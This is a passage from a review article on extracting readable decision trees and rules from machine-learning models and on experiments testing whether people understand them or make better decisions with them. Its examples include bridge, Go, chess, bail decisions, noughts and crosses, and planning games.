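The paper doesn't name any rule that was new to the experts. The closest thing to a discovery is how the second model treats hands with a six-card suit. The experts' rules always bid with such a hand, but the model requires more points as the number of spades increases: five with one spade, seven with two and ten with three. The original 15-node tree contained a hint of this, because it passed when a hand with a long suit had exactly four points. Only two hands supported that branch, so the experts had ignored it.

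Removing a branch based on two hands is reasonable, but here it also removed the first sign of a pattern that may be real. Ventos and colleagues write that the experts had no doubt such borderline zones exist, and that locating them would probably advance knowledge of the game. They suggest further experiments on these zones. These would be easy to run, since the simulation could label another 1,000 hands with six-card suits to test whether the number of spades matters.

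A pattern that passed this check would still describe the simulation, whose solver has access to all four hands, unlike real players. It would also apply only when West and North bid roughly as the experts' 20 rules describe. Nobody tested whether players who learned the five rules then bid better.

### Describing how people plan

Bridge experts had to rewrite their tree by hand. In *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) automated this step with a program called Human-Interpret, which they used to study how people plan.

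The data came from 180 people who played a simple game. A spider sits at the centre of a web, and the player chooses a path for it to the edge. Each point on the web hides a reward or a penalty, and the player can pay 1 to reveal it with a click before choosing. The rewards and penalties are at most 4 nearest the spider and 24 or 48 at the edge. The order in which people click shows how they plan.

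Human-Interpret divides the recorded clicks into groups and fits a mathematical model to each group. It generates new clicks from each model and uses an earlier method, AI-Interpret, to find a short logical formula that describes them. The formula is equivalent to a small decision tree, and Human-Interpret translates it into English. One resulting strategy is to click on the points at the edge until one reveals a 48 or none are left.

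Jain and colleagues had already listed 79 strategies for this game by manually inspecting the clicks. Four of the five strategies in Human-Interpret's typical output were on that list, and Skirzyński and colleagues counted the fifth as an error. Over 21 runs, the program produced 21 different strategies, and they counted the 11 that were not on the list as noise.

A test like this can't detect a discovery, because a real strategy that Jain and colleagues had missed would have counted as a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues also kept only strategies that appeared in at least seven of ten runs, a threshold they chose because it gave the best agreement with the manual list. This is a sensible way to check that the program finds known strategies, but it doesn't test their claim that it can find unknown ones.

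Skirzyński and colleagues argue that the manual analysis underestimated how often people search the edge in order, finishing one branch of the web before starting the next. The manual analysis found this strategy in only 0.36% of cases, compared with 31% for Human-Interpret. According to them, it had mostly classified these people under a more general strategy, searching the edge in any order. They report that the specific strategy fits these people's clicks better.

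This may well be right, but 31% is probably too high. The two strategies together account for 37% of cases in the manual analysis and about 48% in the program's, so moving people from one to the other can't explain the whole difference. Human-Interpret also leaves clicks that are hard to describe out of its descriptions, but still counts them towards the strategy's frequency.

A description that fits a model well can still fit people poorly. The description of another strategy, not clicking at all, matched the model for its group perfectly, but the likelihood of people's actual clicks was only 26% of what it would have been if everyone in the group had followed the description exactly.

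The program can also miss a strategy that its vocabulary cannot express. The vocabulary contained more than 14,000 conditions, but none referred to the second-highest reward. As a result, the program could not describe people who stopped searching after finding two 24s in a row, which happened in about 6% of trials.

Skirzyński and colleagues report that the program took about six days, or about 20 including the two weeks they spent analysing the problem and building the vocabulary. The manual analysis took about 120 days, but it produced 79 strategies, compared with the program's five. Its strategies also predicted people's clicks better, at about four times the rate of random guessing, compared with three times for the program's.

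### What Go players learned from stronger programs

The board game Go offers better evidence that a model can contain knowledge experts lack. Go programs are far stronger than any person, and players learned from them without any extracted tree.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, move 37 of one game. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes him, adds that a further version, AlphaGo Zero, soon beat that one 89–11. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself rather than from human games.

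*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares human and AI players by Elo rating, which predicts how often one player will beat another. No human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 to find out whether people had learned from such programs. They used a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice, which required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. They found that moves improved after superhuman programs arrived,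 and that the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. In their summary, they say only that the programs "may have improved" human decisions.

The timing supports a link between these programs and better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality was fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

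A natural experiment makes it more likely that the programs, rather than something else that changed in 2017, caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is stronger evidence of cause than a trend over time, but it is not conclusive. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, and the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that they didn't improve.

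It is harder to tell what the players learned. Since 2017, human moves have matched those of programs like AlphaGo Zero much more often, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people are copying the programs. A professional who memorises a program's opening moves will score better when a similar program evaluates them, and many of the moves will be new to human play. The moves may be excellent, given how often the programs win, but copying a move in a familiar position requires much less understanding than knowing when the same idea will work elsewhere. Positions that players could not have prepared would be a better test of understanding.

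### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess players specific ideas and measure the result. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

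They began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and preferred one of them. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line than in a rejected one. If *zₜ⁺* and *zₜ⁻* are lists of numbers that describe this activity at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines, the pattern is another list of numbers, *v*, for which

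*v* · *zₜ⁺* ≥ *v* · *zₜ⁻* at every step *t*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The method favours a *v* with mostly zero entries, so that each pattern uses only a small part of the network. Schut and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. They reverse the inequality for concepts that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

Many such patterns would be useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions better, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They had some reason to expect new concepts, because when they compared 17,184 positions from each source, AlphaZero's games produced more varied internal activity than grandmasters' games in two of the network's later layers.

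In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, because White's strongest pieces are well placed to attack Black's king. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes time and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples, and that their comments showed they understood its plans.

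This study comes closer to showing discovery than the Go studies do, because Schut and colleagues chose the ideas in advance and tested people who had studied them. But they tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. They also measured success by agreement with AlphaZero, although this is less of a problem in chess, where the program is much stronger than any human.

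A small decision tree might have taught the grandmasters the same thing, because many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that human principles discourage. A tree can express new combinations of familiar conditions, as the bridge rules do with points and shape. If the new knowledge is mainly about when to apply an old idea, a tree with a few questions might capture some of it.

However, Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them. They describe the queen retreat as an example of, roughly, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A grandmaster can get a sense from several examples of when such a manoeuvre is appropriate, but that phrase would be of little use as a question in a decision tree. AlphaZero's choice also depends on a search that looks many moves ahead, and a few questions about the current position may not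 be enough to reproduce what it finds.

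## Experiments on what people understand from trees and learned rules

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study learned from examples of play. They could have learned something from a decision tree only if they had read it correctly and its rules had helped them choose better moves than the examples alone did. Researchers have tested these two conditions in separate experiments, mostly with students.

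### Reading a tree and reading a list of rules

Bastani and colleagues showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two descriptions of the diabetes forest: an extracted tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. A rule list is a chain of "if, otherwise if" statements in which each rule applies only to patients who did not match any earlier rule.

The students answered five questions about each description. In one, they read about a group of patients, such as those over 50 who were otherwise healthy and took no medication, and had to say whether the tree classified them as high risk. In another, they read that a hospital wanted to reduce diabetes by helping smokers quit, and had to say which patients it should target.

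Over the five questions, the students were more accurate on average with the tree (p = 0.02). They had particular trouble with the rule list when a question depended on the order of the rules. One question required them to realise that only the first three lines mattered for patients who take arthritis medication. Only 65% (about 30 students) got this right, compared with 91% (about 42) for the corresponding question about the tree. Someone reading a rule list has to remember which earlier rules did not apply, whereas a tree lets the reader follow one path and ignore the rest.

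For the pole-balancing policy, the same students compared a 15-node tree with a set of if-then rules. One of the three questions was whether the push depended on the cart's position. The students did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other comparisons of formats conflict. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes one study in which tables did better than trees and lists, and another in which trees did better than tables. In a third, structured text did better than both tables and trees when people had to find the conditions that led to a particular action. The best format probably depends on the question people are asked.

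The smoking question also shows how easily a tree's predictions can be confused with what would happen to patients. The expected answer was the group of patients for whom the tree's prediction depends on smoking, which is a correct reading of the tree. But a hospital that chose patients this way would be assuming that quitting does nothing for the others, when smoking may be missing from their branches only because the tree is small. A physician might have objected to the question, but Bastani and colleagues intended their trees for data scientists and did not recruit physicians for this test.

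### Choosing questions that people recognise

The bridge experts rewrote their tree in terms that players use. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tried to build this preference into the extraction itself. Their program, Trepan Reloaded, adds an ontology to Trepan. An ontology is a formal catalogue of the concepts in a field that records which ones are more general than others. Confalonieri and colleagues expected people to find general concepts easier to understand, so their program multiplies the gain of each possible question by a weight:

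weight = log(number of concepts the feature covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In a small example with 13 concepts, "entity" covers 12 of them and has a weight of about 0.97, while "loan applicant" covers only two and has a weight of 0.27. A question about "loan applicant" would need more than three times as much gain to be chosen over one about "entity". A feature missing from the ontology has a weight of zero, so the tree can never use it.

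Confalonieri and colleagues trained one neural network on heart-disease records and another on loan applications. From each network they extracted small, medium and large trees, both with and without an ontology. They then recruited 63 volunteers from among students, friends and acquaintances, and gave each person trees from one of the two fields. Three of the tasks had correct answers:

- classification: use the tree to find the verdict for a particular case
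- inspection: say whether a statement is true, such as that a woman's level of education can affect the decision
- empowerment: find something that a rejected applicant could change to reverse the tree's verdict.

| Task | Correct, ordinary Trepan | Correct, with ontology | Average time, ordinary Trepan | Average time, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
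| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

The volunteers also felt more confident with the ontology trees and rated them easier to understand. They made more mistakes on more complex trees, with or without an ontology. A third of the answers to the empowerment task were wrong even with the ontology, and 28 of the 63 volunteers had a PhD.

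The experiment used only six trees of each kind, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between individual trees. The benefit might therefore be larger or smaller with a new set of trees.

The ontology hardly affected fidelity, which fell from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease. But the trees could give a very different impression of the network. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the new trees could not use either. In one small tree, the first question was about gender, which the program gave priority because it is a more general concept in the ontology than being married or self-employed.

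A loan officer who read that tree might conclude that the network relies mainly on gender and ignores credit history. Both conclusions could come from the ontology rather than the network, and a drop in fidelity of a tenth of a percentage point would not reveal this. The volunteers answered more questions correctly, but this doesn't show that they understood the network better, because the questions were about the tree.

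### What a correct answer measures

Yuan and colleagues designed the feature-aligned tree, a display that puts all the conditions on the same feature in one column. They tested it with 24 students, who used it to answer ten questions about a model of loan defaults. At least 22 students answered each question correctly, and 233 of the 240 answers were correct overall. Many questions only required students to find something in the picture, such as the node that covered the fewest applicants, and the study didn't compare the display with any other. The test shows that people with some experience of machine learning can quickly learn to read the display.

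Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action their Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four game states. It is hard to draw any conclusion from this test because the paper presents the answers only as charts, with no accuracy figure in the text, and the test had no comparison group.

The test questions also don't seem to fit the published tree. That tree first splits on feature 13, and the paper's worked example uses feature values below 13. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, so the questions may have been written for an earlier version.

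Qian and colleagues also used a language model to explain the tree's decisions in ordinary sentences. The sentences still referred to the features by number, so they helped a player no more than the tree itself did.

In all these tests, the correct answer is the one that follows from the tree or rules, so a perfect score shows that someone understands the surrogate, which may still differ from the target model. If, on the same set of cases, a reader misreads the tree 6% of the time and the tree differs from the model 7% of the time, the reader could be wrong about the model up to 13% of the time.

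Bastani and colleagues checked whether the answers to their questions were also true of the forest. For a question about a group of patients, they found the forest's most common prediction for artificial patients of that kind. For a question about quitting smoking, they compared the forest's predictions before and after changing the patients to non-smokers. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four diabetes questions they could check this way, and the rule list's answers matched on three.

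This is the right kind of check, and a computer could repeat it for hundreds of questions. Four matches out of four is weak evidence, because even if the questions were a random sample, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate of agreement would be 47%.

### How practitioners explore a model

Experts who receive a tree in practice won't usually have a list of questions to answer, so Yuan and colleagues gave seven practitioners at a bank a more open-ended task. They asked the practitioners to explore a loan model through its surrogate rules, think aloud, and summarise how the model behaved. Each session lasted 90 minutes to two hours. Most of the seven were data scientists or researchers, and some also knew a lot about lending.

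The practitioners mostly looked at how a single feature affected the outcome. They almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even though the display included longer rules. If this is typical, many readers will overlook patterns deep in a tree. For example, the nail-fungus pattern in the diabetes tree appears only for patients who are over 50 and have high cholesterol, so a reader must consider at least three conditions together to notice it.

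Practitioners who knew more about lending tended to start with their own hunches and use the rules to check them, while those who knew less explored more freely and followed up whatever stood out. Checking hunches is a good way to validate a model but is less helpful for discovery, because the people best able to recognise a valuable new rule may spend most of their time looking for ones they already expect.

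Seven people are too few to establish either habit. But if experts do read this way, it may help them to first list what they expect to find and then look for branches that are not on the list.

The practitioners also often wanted to change a threshold in a rule and see whether the prediction changed, which the program did not allow.

### When a faithful explanation misleads

People can understand a surrogate perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, designed explanations to mislead people in this way.

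The researchers chose the decision of whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with such decisions, and asked them which of 37 features a model should and should not use. Race and gender were the features that most students wanted to exclude. The features they most wanted to include were whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether the defendant had ever failed to appear in court.

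Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the defendant's jail and court history. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so they could show it to some of the students and find out what they thought of it. They also produced three explanations of the model. Each was a set of if-then rules rather than a tree, and matched the model on more than 97% of test cases.

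In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked these students whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
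| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. With about ten students in each group, a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 88% would occur by chance less than once in 500 experiments. The gap between 70% and 88% is much less certain, so the experiment doesn't establish that including the welcome features increased trust. In their written reasons, the students also focused mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The instructions included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently didn't make the students suspicious enough.

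Such explanations can exist because correlated features can stand in for one another, as Rudin argued in the case of COMPAS. If two features always have the same value and the model uses the forbidden one, an explanation that uses the permitted one will match the model in every case.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. Let *d*(*A*, *B*) be the share of cases on which *A* and *B* give different answers. If *E* is the best explanation of a model *B*, and *E₊* is the best explanation that avoids the forbidden features, then

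*d*(*E₊*, *B*) ≤ *d*(*E*, *B*) + 2*r* + *a*

Here *r* is the share of cases on which *B* differs from the best model of any kind that avoids the forbidden features. The term *a* is the fidelity lost if an explanation of that best model must also avoid them. It should be small, because that model does not use those features.

Suppose the best explanation disagrees with the model on 1% of cases, *r* is 1% and *a* is 0.5%. Then some explanation that never mentions race disagrees with the model on at most 1% + 2% + 0.5% = 3.5% of cases. A company could truthfully report that this explanation has a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

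This can happen without any intent to deceive. An extraction algorithm may happen to select the harmless-looking one of two closely correlated features, and an ontology can leave out an important feature because nobody thought to include it. An expert who checks only whether the features in a tree look sensible could approve a model that uses very different ones.

The experiment is somewhat limited as evidence about real validation because the students were not judges, their answers had no consequences, and each saw only one description of the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani also treated the model as untrustworthy because the students who saw its rules rejected it, and did not measure whether it would make worse decisions than another model. This seems fair for their purpose, because the students who saw the first or third explanation approved a model they would probably have rejected if they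 had known how it worked.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people ask for explanations organised around particular features, such as one showing how the model treats defendants of different races. They tried this with the six remaining students, and only one said they would trust the model. The idea is promising, but with six people, the true proportion who would trust the model could be as high as 64%. The approach also depends on the reader asking about the right feature. Race is an obvious one to ask about, but a physician might never have thought to ask about nail fungus.

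### Michie's test: can the machine teach?

None of these experiments tested whether reading a tree made people better at the task that the model performs. Donald Michie, who wanted to judge learning systems partly on this, distinguished three grades of machine learning:

- Weak: the system performs better as it receives more examples.
- Strong: the system also expresses what it has learned in a symbolic form that people can read, such as rules.
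- Ultra-strong: the system can also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the examples alone.

A typical neural network is a weak learner in this sense. Extracting a readable tree from it is meant to meet the strong standard, but only an experiment with people can show whether the result is ultra-strong.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a measurement:

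effect of the explanation = accuracy of people who receive it − accuracy of people who learn from the examples alone

Both groups are tested on new cases. If people score 75% with the explanation and 60% without it, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation lowered scores.

This is a demanding test because people can learn a lot from examples alone. The rules have to help people more than the examples already do, so even correct rules that people understand can fail.

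According to Ai and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues was the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning. A program learned logical rules from examples, and people who saw the rules became better at classifying new examples. The task was to recognise instances of a concept, so each answer did not depend on the others. In a game, a player also has to think about what will happen after the next move, which makes a rule harder to apply.

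The programs in both lines of work learned their rules directly, from examples or by playing a game, rather than extracting them from an opaque model. The experiments can therefore show whether people benefit from machine-learned rules, but not whether extracting a tree preserves anything worth teaching.

### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Ai and colleagues used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for which a computer can easily determine the best move. Their program, MIPlain, learned how the first player can win, and it expressed the strategy in terms of "pairs". A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Put into words, the rules for the player using X are:

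- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives X exactly two pairs and leaves O with none. O can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives X exactly one pair, such that after O blocks it, X can win in two.

Many people already know how to play noughts and crosses well, which would leave little room for improvement. Ai and colleagues therefore also designed the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks different. The board has three islands with three territories each, and each territory contains one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands work like the three rows in noughts and crosses, and the resources work like the columns and diagonals.

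The experiment compared people who learned by themselves with people who also received explanations based on MIPlain's rules.

1. Everyone learned how to play and what a pair was.
2. Everyone chose a move in 15 positions, five for each of the three kinds of win.
3. In nine training positions, everyone chose between two moves and then found out which was right. One group also saw an explanation in words and pictures.
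4. Everyone chose a move in 15 more positions, which were rotated or reflected versions of the first 15.
5. Everyone described in writing the strategy behind six of their moves.

This design has advantages over the reading tests. The groups practised on the same positions, so the explanations were the main difference between them. Their answers were judged against the best move in the game, not against the program's rules. The first test measured how well people played before any training.

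The last step matters because someone may play well without being able to explain how, and other people cannot easily check or learn such a skill. Ai and colleagues graded the descriptions from 0 to 4. They gave a low grade to answers that mentioned only making a pair, and reserved the highest grade for answers that explained why the move worked, for example that the opponent could block only one of two pairs.

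People who received rules that were short and easy to apply did significantly better than those who learned alone. But when the rules were too complex, people who received them did significantly worse than those who had only the examples. All the rules were correct, so the worse performance did not come from teaching people a false strategy.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window, which limits how hard a useful explanation's rules can be to learn and to use.

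To describe the difficulty of learning, they imagine a person searching through possible sets of rules for the right one. Suppose there are *p* named conditions, such as "has two pairs", and *m* templates for combining them, each with room for at most *j* conditions in its "if" part. The number of possible sets of *n* rules is then about

*mⁿ* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

With four templates, five named conditions and *j* = 2, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 possibilities for one rule, 250,000 for two rules and 125 million for three. Ai and colleagues propose that each group of people has a limit on the number of rules that all its members can understand. They predict that teaching a program's rules will do harm if learning them requires a larger search than this limit allows.

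MIPlain expresses how to win in two moves in only two logical statements. Its strategy for winning in three moves needs five more and also uses the first two, so it is more likely to exceed the limit.

A rule is harder to use when a player must keep more in mind. Ai and colleagues measure this by counting one unit for each symbol in each step of the reasoning. A board counts as 10 units, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. To consider one move, a player starts with the current board and an unknown result, which is 12 units. The answer contains both the old and the new board and adds 21 units, and confirming it adds one more, for a total of 34.

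Ai and colleagues compare the mental effort of using a rule with that of solving the problem using as few kinds of background knowledge as possible. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows only which moves are legal and what counts as a win can find a winning move, but must work through many possible replies. Counting pairs lets the player judge a position without looking as far ahead. Ai and colleagues predict that a rule will not help if it takes at least as much effort to use as the basic method.

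MIPlain's rules take less work to apply than the basic method for wins in two or three moves, but the same amount for a win in one. Under the second condition, the rules should therefore not help with win-in-one positions, which are the easiest because players only have to spot a line they can complete.

The window plausibly explains why correct rules can do harm, but its first limit is hard to use for prediction because it varies between groups and no formula gives its value in advance. In setting up their test, Ai and colleagues treated a set of rules as too complex if participants could not fully recall it. Participants given such rules did worse than people who had never seen them, perhaps because trying to follow a half-remembered rule distracted them from what they could have learned from the examples.

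Both limits are relevant to extracted trees. Ai and colleagues note that some early programs grew decision trees for chess endgames from carefully selected features, but chess experts found the trees too complex to understand. Pruning makes a tree easier to learn, but not necessarily easier to use. A small tree may test something that a player can only work out by looking many moves ahead, while a somewhat larger tree with a convenient concept like "pair" might be easier to apply during a game.

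How people study the rules probably matters too. Ai and colleagues cite psychological studies in which learners often gained little from verbal instructions unless they had a specific problem in front of them. They also cite work suggesting that rules and examples can help when they are part of a particular task. This is a reason to give an expert real cases along with a tree, and to let the expert try them before seeing the answers. Ai and colleagues also suggest studying curriculum learning, which means teaching simpler ideas before the harder ones that build on them. For the Island Game, that could mean making sure players can win in two moves before teaching the strategy for winning in three.

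These experiments did not test a further risk of extracted trees. MIPlain's rules were correct, but an extracted tree may contain artefacts, and people who find it easy to learn and use may follow it even when it is wrong. A tree could therefore meet both of Ai and colleagues' conditions and still make people's decisions worse.

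## Experiments on whether extracted rules improve decisions

Two other research programmes, unlike the noughts-and-crosses experiments, started from a policy that people could not read. Each turned the policy into short advice, gave it to only some players of a game, and compared their scores with those of the other players. In both games the researchers could work out the best play, so they knew how good the advice was before anyone followed it.

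### Paying to look ahead

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) used a game much like the one with the spider and the web. A monkey climbs a tree that hides 12 rewards and penalties. The tree has three branches. Each has one hidden value on the first level and one on the second, then forks to two more on the third, so there are six routes to the top. Here too, the player loses 1 point for each value revealed and then chooses a route. The score is the total along the route minus the points lost for revealing values.

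The game has three versions. At each place, the four possible values are equally likely.

| Version | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Decreasing | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 |
| Constant | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 |

The player's hard decisions are what to reveal and when to stop, since choosing a route after that is easy. Skirzyński and colleagues treat these decisions as a separate decision problem. Each state is what the player might know so far, and the actions are the possible clicks, plus stopping. Each click has a reward of −1. The reward for stopping is the expected value of the best route, with hidden values counted as zero because that is their average.

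There are 4¹² ways to fill in the tree, or nearly 17 million, and a player may know any part of it. Skirzyński and colleagues found the best policy with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by working backwards from its end. The policy averages 39.97 points in the increasing version, 30.14 in the decreasing version and 9.33 in the constant version.

### From the policy to a flowchart

Nobody could memorise what the trained policy does in every state, so AI-Interpret, which Human-Interpret later built on, searches for a short rule that earns nearly as much reward.

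1. Play 64 rounds with the policy. Record every action and what was known at the time.
2. Describe each action by its answers to about 14,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last value revealed was the largest possible.
3. Sort the actions into clusters with similar answers. There were 18 or 23 clusters, depending on the version. Ignore any cluster with less than 2.5% of the actions.
4. Fit logical formulas that accept the recorded actions and reject ones the policy considers worse. Try formulas of increasing length, with up to five conditions in a row.
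5. Let each formula play 100,000 simulated rounds. Of those that score about as well as the best, keep the one with the fewest conditions.
6. If it earns at least 70% of what the policy earns, stop. Otherwise drop the cluster that the formulas describe worst, giving small clusters less weight, and return to step 4.

The last step is the main innovation. Some of the policy's clicks make sense only in rare situations, and a formula that accounts for all of them may be very long or may not exist. An earlier method that tried to describe all the actions at once found a rule in only 26 of 120 attempts, and a version that discarded actions at random found one in 40. AI-Interpret succeeded in all 120, with trees that averaged fewer than three nodes.

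Because AI-Interpret drops clusters, the final rules were based on only 59% of the recorded actions on average, and on barely half in the decreasing and constant versions. AI-Interpret therefore finds a good way to play, but it may differ a good deal from the way the policy plays.

For the increasing version, a player following the resulting flowchart reveals values on the top level until a 48 appears, then stops. Suppose the first click reveals −24 and the second reveals 24. A third click costs 1 point and has a one-in-four chance of revealing a 48, which would improve the best route by 24, so it is worth 6 points on average. The player clicks again and finds a 48. The two lower levels can lower this route's total by at most 12 points or raise another's by at most 12, so no route that ends in 24 can beat it, and further clicks are hardly ever worth their cost.

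In the decreasing version, the flowchart's rule is to reveal all three values on the first level and then move. The best of the three is worth 31.5 points on average, and the clicks subtract 3, leaving 28.5.

The constant version needs a more complicated rule. The player looks along the most promising route on the first two levels until they find a 10, then reveals the two values above it. If the best route now passes through that 10, the player stops. Otherwise, they go back to the lower levels.

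In simulation, the three flowcharts earned 98%, 94% and 75% of the policy's score. Skirzyński and colleagues write that all three perform almost as well as the policy, which overstates how well the third one did.

The experiments tested flowcharts that a program drafted and people then made more readable. The program produced expressions such as "among (not (is observed), has largest depth)", which Skirzyński and colleagues translated by hand into "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" They then reworded the questions after feedback from people who tried them. The bridge experts had to do something similar with their tree.

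### Four experiments with flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. In each of the first three experiments, one group played ten rounds with a flowchart and another played without one. The researchers scored each round by the expected value of the player's best route at the moment of moving, minus fees, so that the score did not depend on luck in what the hidden values turned out to be.

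| Version | Players analysed | Median score without flowchart | Median score with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 157 | 33.25 (83.2% of the optimum) | 36.80 (92.1%) |
| Decreasing | 146 | 22.85 (75.8%) | 24.45 (81.1%) |
| Constant | 119 | 4.00 (42.9%) | 6.20 (66.5%) |

The first and third differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), although the paper's abstract describes all three as significant improvements. The second result is probably weak because people already tend to look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right strategy in the decreasing version. The flowchart helped most in the constant version, where people did worst without it.

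That third experiment was also the most demanding, taking 51 minutes on average compared with about ten for the others. Both groups practised answering the kind of questions in the flowchart. Skirzyński and colleagues excluded 30 of the 149 recruits, who needed four or more attempts to pass a quiz. The result therefore applies to people who could learn the flowchart's terms with some effort.

Players who had the flowcharts did not follow them closely. In the increasing version, the median share of clicks that agreed with the flowchart was 74.1% for people who had it and 46.6% for people who did not. In the constant version, the shares were 54.0% and 33.5%.

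These shares are probably higher than they would be outside the laboratory, because Skirzyński and colleagues based the bonus for players with a flowchart on how well they followed it. Everyone else's bonus depended on their score. The experiments show that people who are paid to follow such a rule can do so and will score better, but not that they would choose to follow it. The difference in scores is still convincing, since the flowchart groups scored higher even though their bonus didn't depend on their scores.

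The fourth experiment compared the flowcharts with training through feedback. Of the 440 players in the analysis, 214 had a flowchart and 226 received feedback. After each round, players in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been towards the best route. If it had not, they had to wait, and they waited longer if they had lost more points.

Across all three versions, the median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback. Typical scores ranged from about 5 to about 35 depending on the version, so the overall gap of almost 6 points does not describe the gain in any one of them. Scores were higher with flowcharts than with feedback in the increasing and constant versions, with no detectable difference in the decreasing version (p = 0.94).

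Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts improve decisions more than conventional training does. The comparison seems to favour the flowcharts, because the conventional training gave feedback only on the first move, while most of the skill lies in choosing what to reveal. One of the group's earlier tutoring programs, which gave feedback on how people planned, would have been a stronger comparison.

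The flowchart also stayed on the screen during the test. This is a fair way to test a decision aid, such as a chart on the wall of a clinic. To measure what players had learned from the flowchart, the researchers would have had to remove it and let them keep playing. Donald Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning concerns what people can do after they have been taught, so these experiments do not show whether the flowcharts meet that standard.

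### Choosing the one tip that matters most

A player who does most things well may not need a whole decision tree. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) looked for the single sentence of advice that would most improve how people already play.

Their game is set in a kitchen, where the player manages three virtual workers, a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to make four burgers as quickly as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The chef takes 4 time steps to cook a burger and 6 to plate it, the sous-chef takes 8 and 2, and the server takes 12 and 1. Players discover these times only by assigning the jobs. When a worker is free and the only available job is one they do slowly, the player has to decide whether to assign it or leave the worker idle until a better job comes up.

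The best possible time is 20 steps with all three workers and 34 steps in a harder version where the chef is away.

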